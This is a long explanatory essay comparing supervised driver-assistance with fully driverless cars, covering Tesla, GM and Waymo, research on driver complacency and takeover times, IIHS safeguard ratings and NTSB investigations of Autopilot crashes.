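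GM and Ford both plan to remove supervision one type of road at a time. In October 2025 GM announced "eyes-off" driving, which would be conditional automation, for 2028. It plans to start on highways with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, using lidar and radar as well as cameras. In January 2026 Ford named the same year for its own version. Both companies therefore share Tesla's belief that a supervised product can become an unsupervised one, but they expect this to happen first on the easiest roads, whereas Tesla set out to handle all roads at once.

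### What the supervisor hides

Critics object that a good supervised record doesn't show that a car is ready to drive alone, because the record reflects both the car and its driver. Imagine two systems with the same supervised record of one crash per million miles. The first makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its drivers catch 99 out of 100. The second makes one every 500,000 miles, and its drivers catch half. Without drivers, the first would crash 100 times as often and the second only twice as often.

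Even a billion supervised miles would only give a more precise crash rate for the person and the software combined. The figure that matters is how often the person prevented a crash. Electrek complained in 2025 that nobody outside Tesla had this figure, even for the Austin monitors, who were trained employees in a small fleet.

Tesla can answer that it has data on the interventions, so it doesn't have to rely on the combined record. Its engineers can replay each intervention in simulation without the driver's action to estimate what the car would have done. This method is sound in principle, but its accuracy depends on how realistically the simulation predicts other people's behaviour, and outsiders can't check it without Tesla's data.

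The company also answers that it removed people gradually and monitored the results. In July 2026 Elluswamy reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Musk added that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and prompt regulators to act against the company, so Tesla was expanding only as fast as it could without hurting anyone (transcript from AllMind AI).

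Unsupervised miles are the right kind of evidence, but there were too few of them. By a standard statistical rule, no notable incidents in 380,000 miles is still compatible with a true rate of one in about 127,000 miles, which is roughly nine years of driving for a typical American. Tesla also decided which incidents were "notable". Motorhead counted about three reported crashes a month involving the driverless cars between May and July, so Tesla must have judged some of them too minor to mention.

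The gradual removal also supports the original plan less than it seems to. Tesla removed the driver from its taxis in much the same way Waymo had, by putting paid monitors in a small fleet, keeping it to a few cities and having remote workers rescue stuck cars. Customers' miles may have given Tesla better software to begin with, and its fleet has grown quickly since the summer. But a privately owned Tesla in rural Montana has no service area, and no monitor has tried the local roads first. Version 15 will have to work there too if Musk's software update is to do what he told investors it would.

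## The case for removing the driver

Google also began with a car that a person would supervise. It gave up the idea after lending such cars to its employees and filming them, and the project that became Waymo has since aimed only at cars that need no driver.

### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012 Google's engineers thought their software was good enough for people outside the team to try. They lent Lexus cars to employees who volunteered to use them on the freeway part of their commutes. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how each volunteer drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. The team told the volunteers to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this, and they knew a camera was filming them. According to John Krafcik, Waymo's former chief executive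 (cited in Crider, 2020), they could take their hands off the wheel, but Google would take the car away from anyone who stopped paying attention.

The volunteers liked the cars. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work, because traffic no longer wore her out. But the videos also showed a man turning round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone. Other volunteers texted, put on make-up or used a laptop, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. Matousek reports in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* that one fell asleep at about 55 mph. Krafcik said the company decided a couple of days later to work only on cars that never need a person to take over.

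Accounts of the trial give different years, most likely because it began in late 2012 and ran into 2013. According to the 2015 account, it started in autumn 2012. In Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), a company spokeswoman dated the filmed tests to 2013, the year Krafcik also gave for the decision. The public first saw the videos on 30 October 2017.

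In its safety report, Waymo (2020) describes the system Google tested as Level 3. By SAE's definitions it was Level 2, or partial automation, because the volunteers had to watch the road throughout.

This was an informal trial, and Google never published data from it. The number of volunteers is uncertain, since Crider gives it as dozens and Jalopnik as a handful. Nobody outside the company knows how many hours they drove, how often they looked away, or how often the same people picked up their phones in ordinary cars. Krafcik, who told the story most often, joined the company only in 2015.

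The trial is still reasonable evidence that instructions and signed promises don't keep people watching the road, because these drivers worked for the company and knew about the camera. It is weaker evidence about driver monitoring like GM's, because Google's accounts mention a camera that recorded drivers and a threat to take the car back, but no alarm to make them look up.

### Why not stop halfway

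In a 2019 speech at the Frankfurt motor show, Krafcik concluded from the trial that the better a driver-assistance system gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much (Waymo 2019). Drivers' minds wander when a system works well, and they then have to help it at short notice, which Google called the "handoff problem". Drivers stay alert with a clumsy system because they have to correct it every few minutes, but few people would want one.

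If that is right, two designs are sensible. The person can drive, with emergency braking as a backup, or the car can do all the driving without ever relying on the person. Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University who studies how people interact with automated cars, similarly told Matousek that people would never intervene reliably enough to make the designs in between safe.

The argument that partial automation is a trap holds only if drivers' attention falls about as fast as the software improves, and Google's trial measured neither rate.

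The argument also isn't a reason to choose one of the two stopping places over the other. Someone who accepts it could build better emergency braking and leave the driver in charge. Google acknowledged in its 2015 account that it chose to remove the driver partly because it wanted to carry people who can't drive. Scott Young, who chairs the board of a charity for blind people in Tampa, said in a Waymo post that transport is the biggest barrier to independence for the charity's clients.

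In August 2026 Waymo added an engineering argument against trying to turn driver assistance into autonomy. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that plan "a false summit", arguing that people compensate for difficulties without noticing, so some problems appear only when the car drives alone. This repeats the objection to supervised mileage and adds that no amount of supervised driving can replace driverless miles. Waymo has more of those miles than any American rival, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour its head start. The argument also raises a difficulty for Waymo, which had to send out its first driverless car before it had any driverless experience.

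### What takes the driver's place

A supervising driver catches the software's mistakes and takes over if something breaks. Waymo has to do both with equipment.

The case for removing the driver starts with sensors that fail in different conditions. Lidar measures shape and distance by day or night, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar still works in heavy rain or fog. According to the 2020 safety report, the sensors have a range of up to 300 metres. The car also compares what they detect with a detailed map Waymo made in advance, so the computer can focus on whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

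A separate layer of software then checks each path the driving software proposes against traffic laws and physical limits, and blocks any that violate them. The company added this layer because a single neural network that turns images directly into steering commands is hard to inspect when it goes wrong.

Broken parts are a simpler problem. The car has backup steering and brakes, and a second computer that can bring it to a stop if the main one fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main brakes and the backup each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one fault, such as a loss of shared power, can disable both, the backup adds much less protection. For this reason, Waymo (2017) lists backup power alongside backup brakes and steering.

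The operating domain limits the situations this equipment has to handle. The car won't accept a trip outside its service area, and if conditions become unsuitable, it is supposed to stop somewhere safe. Stopping safely depends on the car detecting that something is wrong, as Waymo's freeway trouble in 2026 showed.

### One city at a time

Waymo removed the driver in stages. It made its first trip on public roads with nobody at the wheel in 2015. Its Arizona taxi service started in 2018 but still had backup drivers the following year, and the public could not book driverless rides until October 2020. Waymo took about seven years to get from the decision to remove the driver to a product, and it could have been selling a supervised system during that time.

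The company repeats a shorter version of this process in each city. It first maps the streets and tests with a specialist at the wheel, as it planned to do in Munich from autumn 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Employees then ride with no one at the wheel, followed by members of the public on a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app.

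These last stages can now go quickly. On 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would soon take the specialists out of its cars in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas, with only employees riding at first. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that public riders in the first three of these cities began getting access at the start of September. By 14 October anyone could book a ride in San Diego or Tampa.

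Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. They had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own analysis.

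The company says little about how it divides the fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays estimates that Bloomberg made at the start of September:

| Area | Cars | Service area (square km) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 860 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 310 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 900 |
| Austin | More than 300 | More than 390 |
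| Miami | More than 200 | 260 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 130 |
| Denver | Dozens | 155 |

More than half of the cars were in the two Californian areas, so Waymo's national presence is thinner than its list of cities suggests.

### Advice from Arizona and the Philippines

A Waymo car with no driver can still get help from a person. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explained how this works in a letter to Senator Ed Markey in February 2026.

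When the car reaches something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round it, the software sends a request to a free worker with the right training. Some requests are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while for others the worker must suggest a path. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between the car and an American centre, and about 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. Including the time the worker needs to look and reply, an answer takes seconds.

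Meanwhile the car keeps driving and working on the problem. McNamara wrote that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. If advice arrives, the software checks it against the current scene and can delay or refuse it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before following a worker's suggested path. The worker then returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different city. If the connection drops, the car is supposed to find a place to pull over by itself.

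Waymo's latest published staffing figures are also from February. About 70 workers were on duty at any time, at sites in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Roughly half the workforce was in the United States and half in the Philippines. A specialist team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. The team also has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, although Waymo said it had been used only in training. The fleet has since grown by about a third, and the company has not said how many workers it has added.

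Critics conclude that Waymo has moved the human to an office and that the car still depends on help. The staffing figures allow a rough test. With seventy people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week. In February the cars were driving about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for every hour of staff work. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 17 hours of driving. So even if the staff were busy every minute, they would be attending to the cars for about 6% of the cars' driving time, compared with 100% in a taxi with a human driver.

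The human's work has also changed. Google's commuters had to watch a road on which almost nothing went wrong, then react immediately when something did. A remote worker doesn't watch any particular car, but answers questions sent by cars that need help. Because the car brakes by itself in an emergency, a slow answer usually delays the passenger and perhaps the traffic behind.

But even if cars get help only a small share of the time, that help can involve a large share of the difficult decisions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars get help. Waymo says requests for help per mile have fallen, but it treats the numbers as a trade secret. The senator's staff also objected that the workers in the Philippines need only a local driving licence.

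Their most serious evidence is a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car wrong information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. Waymo has removed the human driver, but a remote worker's mistake can still send a car where it shouldn't go, and the public can't tell how often the cars rely on these workers.

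### Cost, coverage and test drivers

Driverless cars are expensive to build and run. Each one carries lidar and duplicate parts, and somebody has to clean it, charge it and fetch it when it gets stuck. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. At that rate, the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover the cost of almost two miles of driving.

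Waymo's defenders can reply that taxis with drivers also travel empty between fares, and that those drivers need to earn a living. A taxi can also spread the cost of its equipment over many customers, which is a good reason to start with taxis. Half a million rides a week among 4,000 cars is about 18 rides per car per day, far more than a family car would make. Plans for a fleet five times the size show that Waymo's managers expect the taxis to make money, but neither the plans nor the number of rides shows that they do.

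Limited coverage is a harder objection to answer. In October 2026 Waymo served just 24 square miles of Las Vegas, and the freeway suspension has made some trips elsewhere slower. The company is growing rapidly, and late that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas. A small operating domain is also part of what makes driverless service possible. But expanding to new places takes time, and Waymo doesn't expect its first riders in Toronto until 2028. Wider coverage also brings new problems. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. For now, someone in a small town can realistically choose only between a car with driver assistance and one without it.

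One objection to Waymo's method is that it needs supervising drivers too. Its test specialists sit behind the wheel of a car that seldom errs, just as Google's commuters did. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, which showed that even a paid safety driver can fail to supervise properly. Waymo replies that its test drivers are trained employees and that it manages their fatigue. They also supervise for a limited period, in a fleet much smaller than the millions of cars with partial automation.

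That reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and supervision ends for only one city and one type of car at a time. In July 2026, with thousands of driverless taxis already in service, Waymo began testing its software in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist on board.

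## Can people supervise a car that rarely makes mistakes?

Waymo's test specialists and Tesla's customers watch cars that rarely make mistakes. Psychologists studied this kind of work in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone did it in a car, and many concluded that people do it badly.

### The work that automation leaves behind

The best-known account, *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over if it fails. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as many tasks as possible and leaves the operators the rest. The operators then have to handle emergencies without the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

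Casner, Hutchins and Norman argued in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016) that drivers pay less attention as the automation improves, the same conclusion Google drew from its commuters.

Airline pilots supervise autopilots for hours and flying is very safe, but unlike most drivers, pilots train for failures, work in pairs and, at cruising altitude, usually have much longer to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge thought the time available was decisive. An operator can take over a process that will run on safely for several minutes. If a failure can do its damage within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and without one "the process should not be built if the costs of failure are unacceptable". Automatic emergency braking is one such response, but a partial automation system that steers towards a closed lane at 70 mph relies on the driver alone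 to intervene.

### Vigilance, awareness, skill and trust

Supervisors can fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

People supervising a car that rarely makes mistakes can lose vigilance and stop looking. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

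Automation complacency instead arises because the person has learned to leave the machine alone. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers had to step in when it missed one. The system was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers, while its reliability rose and fell for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the unchanging system were missing many more of its failures than the others. When volunteers only had to watch the system, they caught its failures well whether or not its reliability varied.

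It is sensible for people with other work to do to look less often at a machine that seldom fails, though the word "complacency" makes this sound like a fault. The experiment suggests that a driver using a phone is much more likely to become complacent than one who only watches the road. It provides less evidence about what happens over months, or with a machine that fails once a year.

A supervisor can also look up and not understand the scene. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver builds up similar knowledge, such as which car behind is catching up and which lorry has been drifting. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that people supervising a hands-off system made their first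 relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove themselves. When they were driving, most acted before the hazard forced them to.

Operators also lose skill when they don't practice. An operator who is out of practice tends to overshoot when moving a process to a new setting, and having to correct the error adds work at the worst moment. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Today's drivers learned in ordinary cars, and most still drive by hand for part of every trip, so loss of skill is probably the least urgent of these problems on the road. It would matter more for someone who learned to drive in a car that steered itself.

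Finally, people can watch the road attentively and still trust the car too much. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom supervised a nearly faultless system for 30 minutes. The car ahead then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that their own car would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Only drivers with high trust in the system crashed. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes, and requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no difference.

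The other 55 drivers avoided the object, so "humanly impossible" is too strong. But the test lasted only half an hour, and people who have used a system for a year may trust it more. An alarm might have alerted an inattentive driver, but those who hit the object were already watching and failed to realise that they had to act.

Some people in the industry blame marketing for this kind of trust. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the more than 1,000 transport specialists polled in ten countries thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. Brembo, a brake maker, paid for the poll, which measured opinions rather than crashes.

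### The arithmetic of rare errors

Driver complacency can outweigh an improvement in the software. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 100 miles and its driver misses 1% of these errors, so one goes uncaught every 10,000 miles. An update reduces the rate to one error every 1,000 miles, but the driver now sees so few that he misses 20% of them. One error then goes uncaught every 5,000 miles, which is twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors. The table extends the example, and all its numbers are invented.

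| Miles between errors | Share the driver misses | Miles between uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |

An update makes this driver worse off only if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. That share can't exceed 100%, so once the car makes fewer than one error in 10,000 miles, it is safer than it was at the start even if the driver is asleep. Complacency can therefore cancel years of improvement, but not indefinitely. A company that expects to get through this more dangerous period quickly has some reason to keep going, though its customers and everyone around them bear the risk in the meantime.

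The example also shows why drivers get less practice at handling errors as the car improves. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year on the system would see 120 errors a year from the first car, 12 from the second and about one from the third.

The crucial number is how quickly drivers become less attentive as a car improves, and the experiments have measured this only in part. In the test-track experiment, 28% of drivers failed to deal with a staged hazard after half an hour in a nearly perfect car. That result doesn't show what the same people would have done in a car that made a mistake every ten minutes.

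### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have often measured how long a person takes to resume control, which is a narrower question than whether people can supervise the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, taken from different experimental conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

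At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres every second, so if the driver needs 2.7 seconds to take over, the car travels about 84 metres before the driver is in control.

In comparisons within the same experiment, holding a device such as a phone delayed the takeover by 1.33 seconds on average, or another 41 metres at 70 mph. An alert saved 0.58 seconds compared with no alert. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, so the overall average may understate how long an unpractised driver would take in a first real emergency.

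Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied routine handovers such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 participants rode in a simulator at 70 mph, either watching the system or reading a newspaper, and resumed control when prompted. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). During the slowest handover, the car would have travelled about 800 metres. Reading made people slower and their times more variable.

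Some of the slow drivers were probably in no hurry, so 25.7 seconds doesn't show how quickly people can respond in a crisis. Still, a warning time based on the average would be too short for drivers that slow. Stanton wanted designers to allow for the full range of drivers, and Zhang and colleagues agree that crashes depend on the slowest responses. They also found that response times usually varied more when the average was longer.

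Their 2.72-second figure is also weaker evidence about partial automation than it seems. Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2, and just 34 came from conditions without an alert, although Level 2 drivers often get no alert. Experimenters left out participants who never responded, which makes the averages look better. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so participants have less reason to hurry.

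People can take over faster in real cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably test drivers who expected trouble, so their times don't show how quickly an ordinary owner would take over.

### Why a fast hand on the wheel is not enough

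Drivers can respond quickly but unsafely. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under pressure reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Eriksson warned that a driver with too little time might swerve or change lanes suddenly, which could cause a crash where there had been no danger.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and explain why hand position is a poor guide to whether a driver has taken over. The time people take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, because much of the movement is reflex. Deciding what to do takes longer and varies more. Liang and colleagues therefore count a takeover as complete at the first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. Such an input shows only that the driver has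 acted, not that the action was safe, since turning into an occupied lane also counts.

In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, which the review includes, drivers took over in an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds before a hazard and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. Even those with seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation.

The review suggests giving drivers much more time than the takeover itself requires. In ten studies that recommended a warning time, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and the recommended time left another 6.00 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 270 metres in those 8.65 seconds, so a Level 3 car would have to recognise a closed lane from that far away. But if the request comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues want cars to predict how long each driver will need and adjust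 the warning to suit, though they say the method needs more testing.

A Level 2 driver whose car hasn't noticed the cones gets none of this time.

### What drivers do after a month

Simulator studies last minutes or hours, and habits take longer to form. Google's commuters gave an early sign of what happens on real roads, but the company published no data. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab have since lent cars to volunteers for about a month at a time and filmed them driving.

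IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS published these corrected figures after finding errors in how it had coded the video.

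A larger study of the same car followed 29 drivers. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than with it off. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, picked for their frequent highway driving, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning.

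Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would have done something distracting anyway. The comparison with manual driving could therefore overstate the effect of the automation. The choice of road is a weaker explanation for the increase over the month, unless people also changed where they used the system.

The same report describes how 14 people new to partial automation adapted to the alerts in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Its Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the volunteers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving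 it enough.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Around each reminder, they also looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often than at first, and they let go again sooner afterwards. Only 72 reminders escalated. Of those, 16 ended in a lockout, and 12 of the lockouts involved the same driver.

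Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, said the results showed that escalating alerts are very effective at changing what drivers do. In this case, drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel at the right time, because that was what the car measured. This may still have made them safer, since several short lapses could be less dangerous than one long one, but the study couldn't establish whether it did. Tesla now uses a camera as well, so a nudge alone may no longer be enough to stop the alerts.

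Tesla owners describe similar habits in interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One forgot to nudge the wheel while "listening to music or on a phone call or something" until the system switched itself off. Another found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

The three studies had at most 53 volunteers in total, so the exact percentages are not reliable. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because it appears in two makes of car with different kinds of alert. The studies can't show how many of the distracted drivers would have missed a real error.

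### Can better design keep drivers alert?

Defenders of partial automation can reply that these cars had crude safeguards, and that an eye-tracking camera like GM's, combined with escalating alerts and lockouts, would work better.

IIHS began rating such safeguards in March 2024. Its engineers covered the camera, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free systems, held a foam block the size of a phone. They also ignored the alerts to see what the car would do. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal, 11 poor and none good. The table shows five of the systems. "Shared steering" means that the driver can adjust the car's position in its lane without switching off the steering support.

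| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Shared steering | Use of other safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
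| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |

No system earned a good rating from IIHS for driver monitoring. Even the overall winner was rated only marginal, and GM's Super Cruise was rated poor despite its camera. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that at least one system did well in each category, so manufacturers already knew how to fix the faults, but this was too generous about driver monitoring.

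The ratings cover cars that are now fairly old. IIHS still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026, all from model years 2021 to 2024. The two Tesla systems ran software from before a December 2023 recall.

Even a car with a good rating could travel a long way before responding to an inattentive driver. The standard gives a car up to 10 seconds to start a combined alert, such as a light and a sound, and up to 35 seconds to begin slowing down. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in 35. Lexus Teammate was much quicker, with alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16, but at that speed the car still travels about 125 metres before the alerts. Shorter limits would catch more lapses but also produce more alerts for drivers who had only glanced at a mirror.

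People can also come to rely on warnings instead of watching for themselves. Casner, Hutchins and Norman describe how this happened in aviation with an alert that sounds as an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude. Designers meant it as a backup for pilots who were watching the altimeter, but some pilots began to wait for the alert. Drivers do the same if they look up only when the car beeps.

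Shared steering, in which the system keeps helping while the driver turns the wheel, is meant to keep the driver involved without an alarm. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way, while Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel a little. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey in which 1,260 regular users of these systems watched videos of a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. Owners of systems with shared steering were less likely than owners of the other two to say they would stay hands-free, by 40% when the pickup stayed close to the lane line and by 48% when it weaved.

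Mueller's explanation is that drivers hesitate to intervene if they will then have to switch the system on again. This is plausible, but the drivers were responding to a video, and people may behave differently at 70 mph. Only two manufacturers used each design, and Ford and Nissan may attract more cautious customers than GM and Tesla, or teach them different habits. Most owners also thought their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. If the design affects them, it must do so through experience they haven't consciously noticed. A trial that gave similar drivers the same car with and without shared steering would be much better evidence.

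Cameras have a more basic limit, since they can show where someone is looking but not what that person expects the car to do. The test-track drivers who hit the object were looking at it, so even a perfect eye-tracker would have classed them as attentive. Liang and colleagues say sensors for a driver's mental state, such as wearable heart-rate monitors, are still at an early stage and prone to interference. Better safeguards are worth having because they shorten lapses and detect when someone has fallen asleep or picked up a phone, but they do little for a driver who watches the hazard and waits for the car to brake.

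Another design reverses the roles, so the person drives and the automation takes over when they look away from the road. *Adaptive automation* tested this in a simulator. Driver monitoring would determine when the machine helps, much as in Toyota's Guardian, and the person would stay in practice and aware of the scene by driving. But each drive lasted under six minutes on an empty track, and the eye-tracker sometimes lost track of people's eyes, more often for some participants than others. On a real road, a driver whose eyes the tracker couldn't follow might look down at a phone and get no help.

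## What investigated crashes show about handovers

Unlike researchers, who stage hazards in experiments, crash investigators start from a real collision and work backwards, often using data that the car stored in the last few seconds before the crash. The fullest American accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that determines the probable cause of selected crashes. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order a recall. NHTSA can order recalls, and it investigates whether a whole line of cars has a defect.

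The table covers six crashes. "Time available" starts when the hazard came into view, except at Mountain View, where it starts when the car began to leave its lane, and at Tempe, where it starts when the sensors first detected the pedestrian.

| Crash | Time available | What the system did | What the person did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | At least 7 seconds | No warning or braking | Nothing | No warning; outside the operating domain |
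| Mountain View, 2018 | About 6 seconds | Steered out of the lane and sped up | Nothing | No warning |
| Tempe, 2018 | 5.6 seconds | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Looked up about 1 second before impact | Warning too late |
| San Antonio, 2024 | About 12 seconds | Attention alerts 29 and 8 seconds before; no braking | Glanced up, then back at a screen | Warning ignored after a glance |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | 5 seconds at most | Attention alert 26 seconds before; no braking | Faced forward, probably looking at a phone | Warning ignored after a glance |
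| Katy, 2026 | Not established | Driver overrode it | Pressed the accelerator to the floor | Wrong human input |

In the takeover experiments, people took control in less than three seconds on average. The first four people in the table had more time than that but hadn't noticed that they needed to act, so slow reactions don't explain their crashes.

### No warning

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling on a highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on and the speed set at 74 mph. A truck turned across the road, and the car went under its trailer, killing him. Habib reported for NHTSA in *Investigation PE 16-007* that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that Brown took no action. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds.

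Brown had not tried to control the car for at least two minutes. In 37 minutes on Autopilot he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, according to EHS Today (2017). The wheel sensor may have missed a light touch, but he had plainly left the driving to the car.

Autopilot did not malfunction in Brown's crash. CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’* reports the NTSB's finding that the system was not designed to recognise a truck crossing from a side road. Tesla intended it for motorways with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses, but the car did not prevent Brown from using it outside that operating domain.

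The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. It recommended that all carmakers prevent such systems from working on roads they are not designed for, as PropertyCasualty360's *Tesla automation faulted by NTSB in 2016 fatal Florida crash* (2017) reported.

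By contrast, NHTSA's *PE 16-007* (2017) had closed an inquiry into 43,781 Teslas that January without identifying a defect. NHTSA had asked mainly whether the technology worked as designed, while the NTSB also asked what the design encouraged people to do. Tesla did not adopt the restriction the NTSB wanted. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died.

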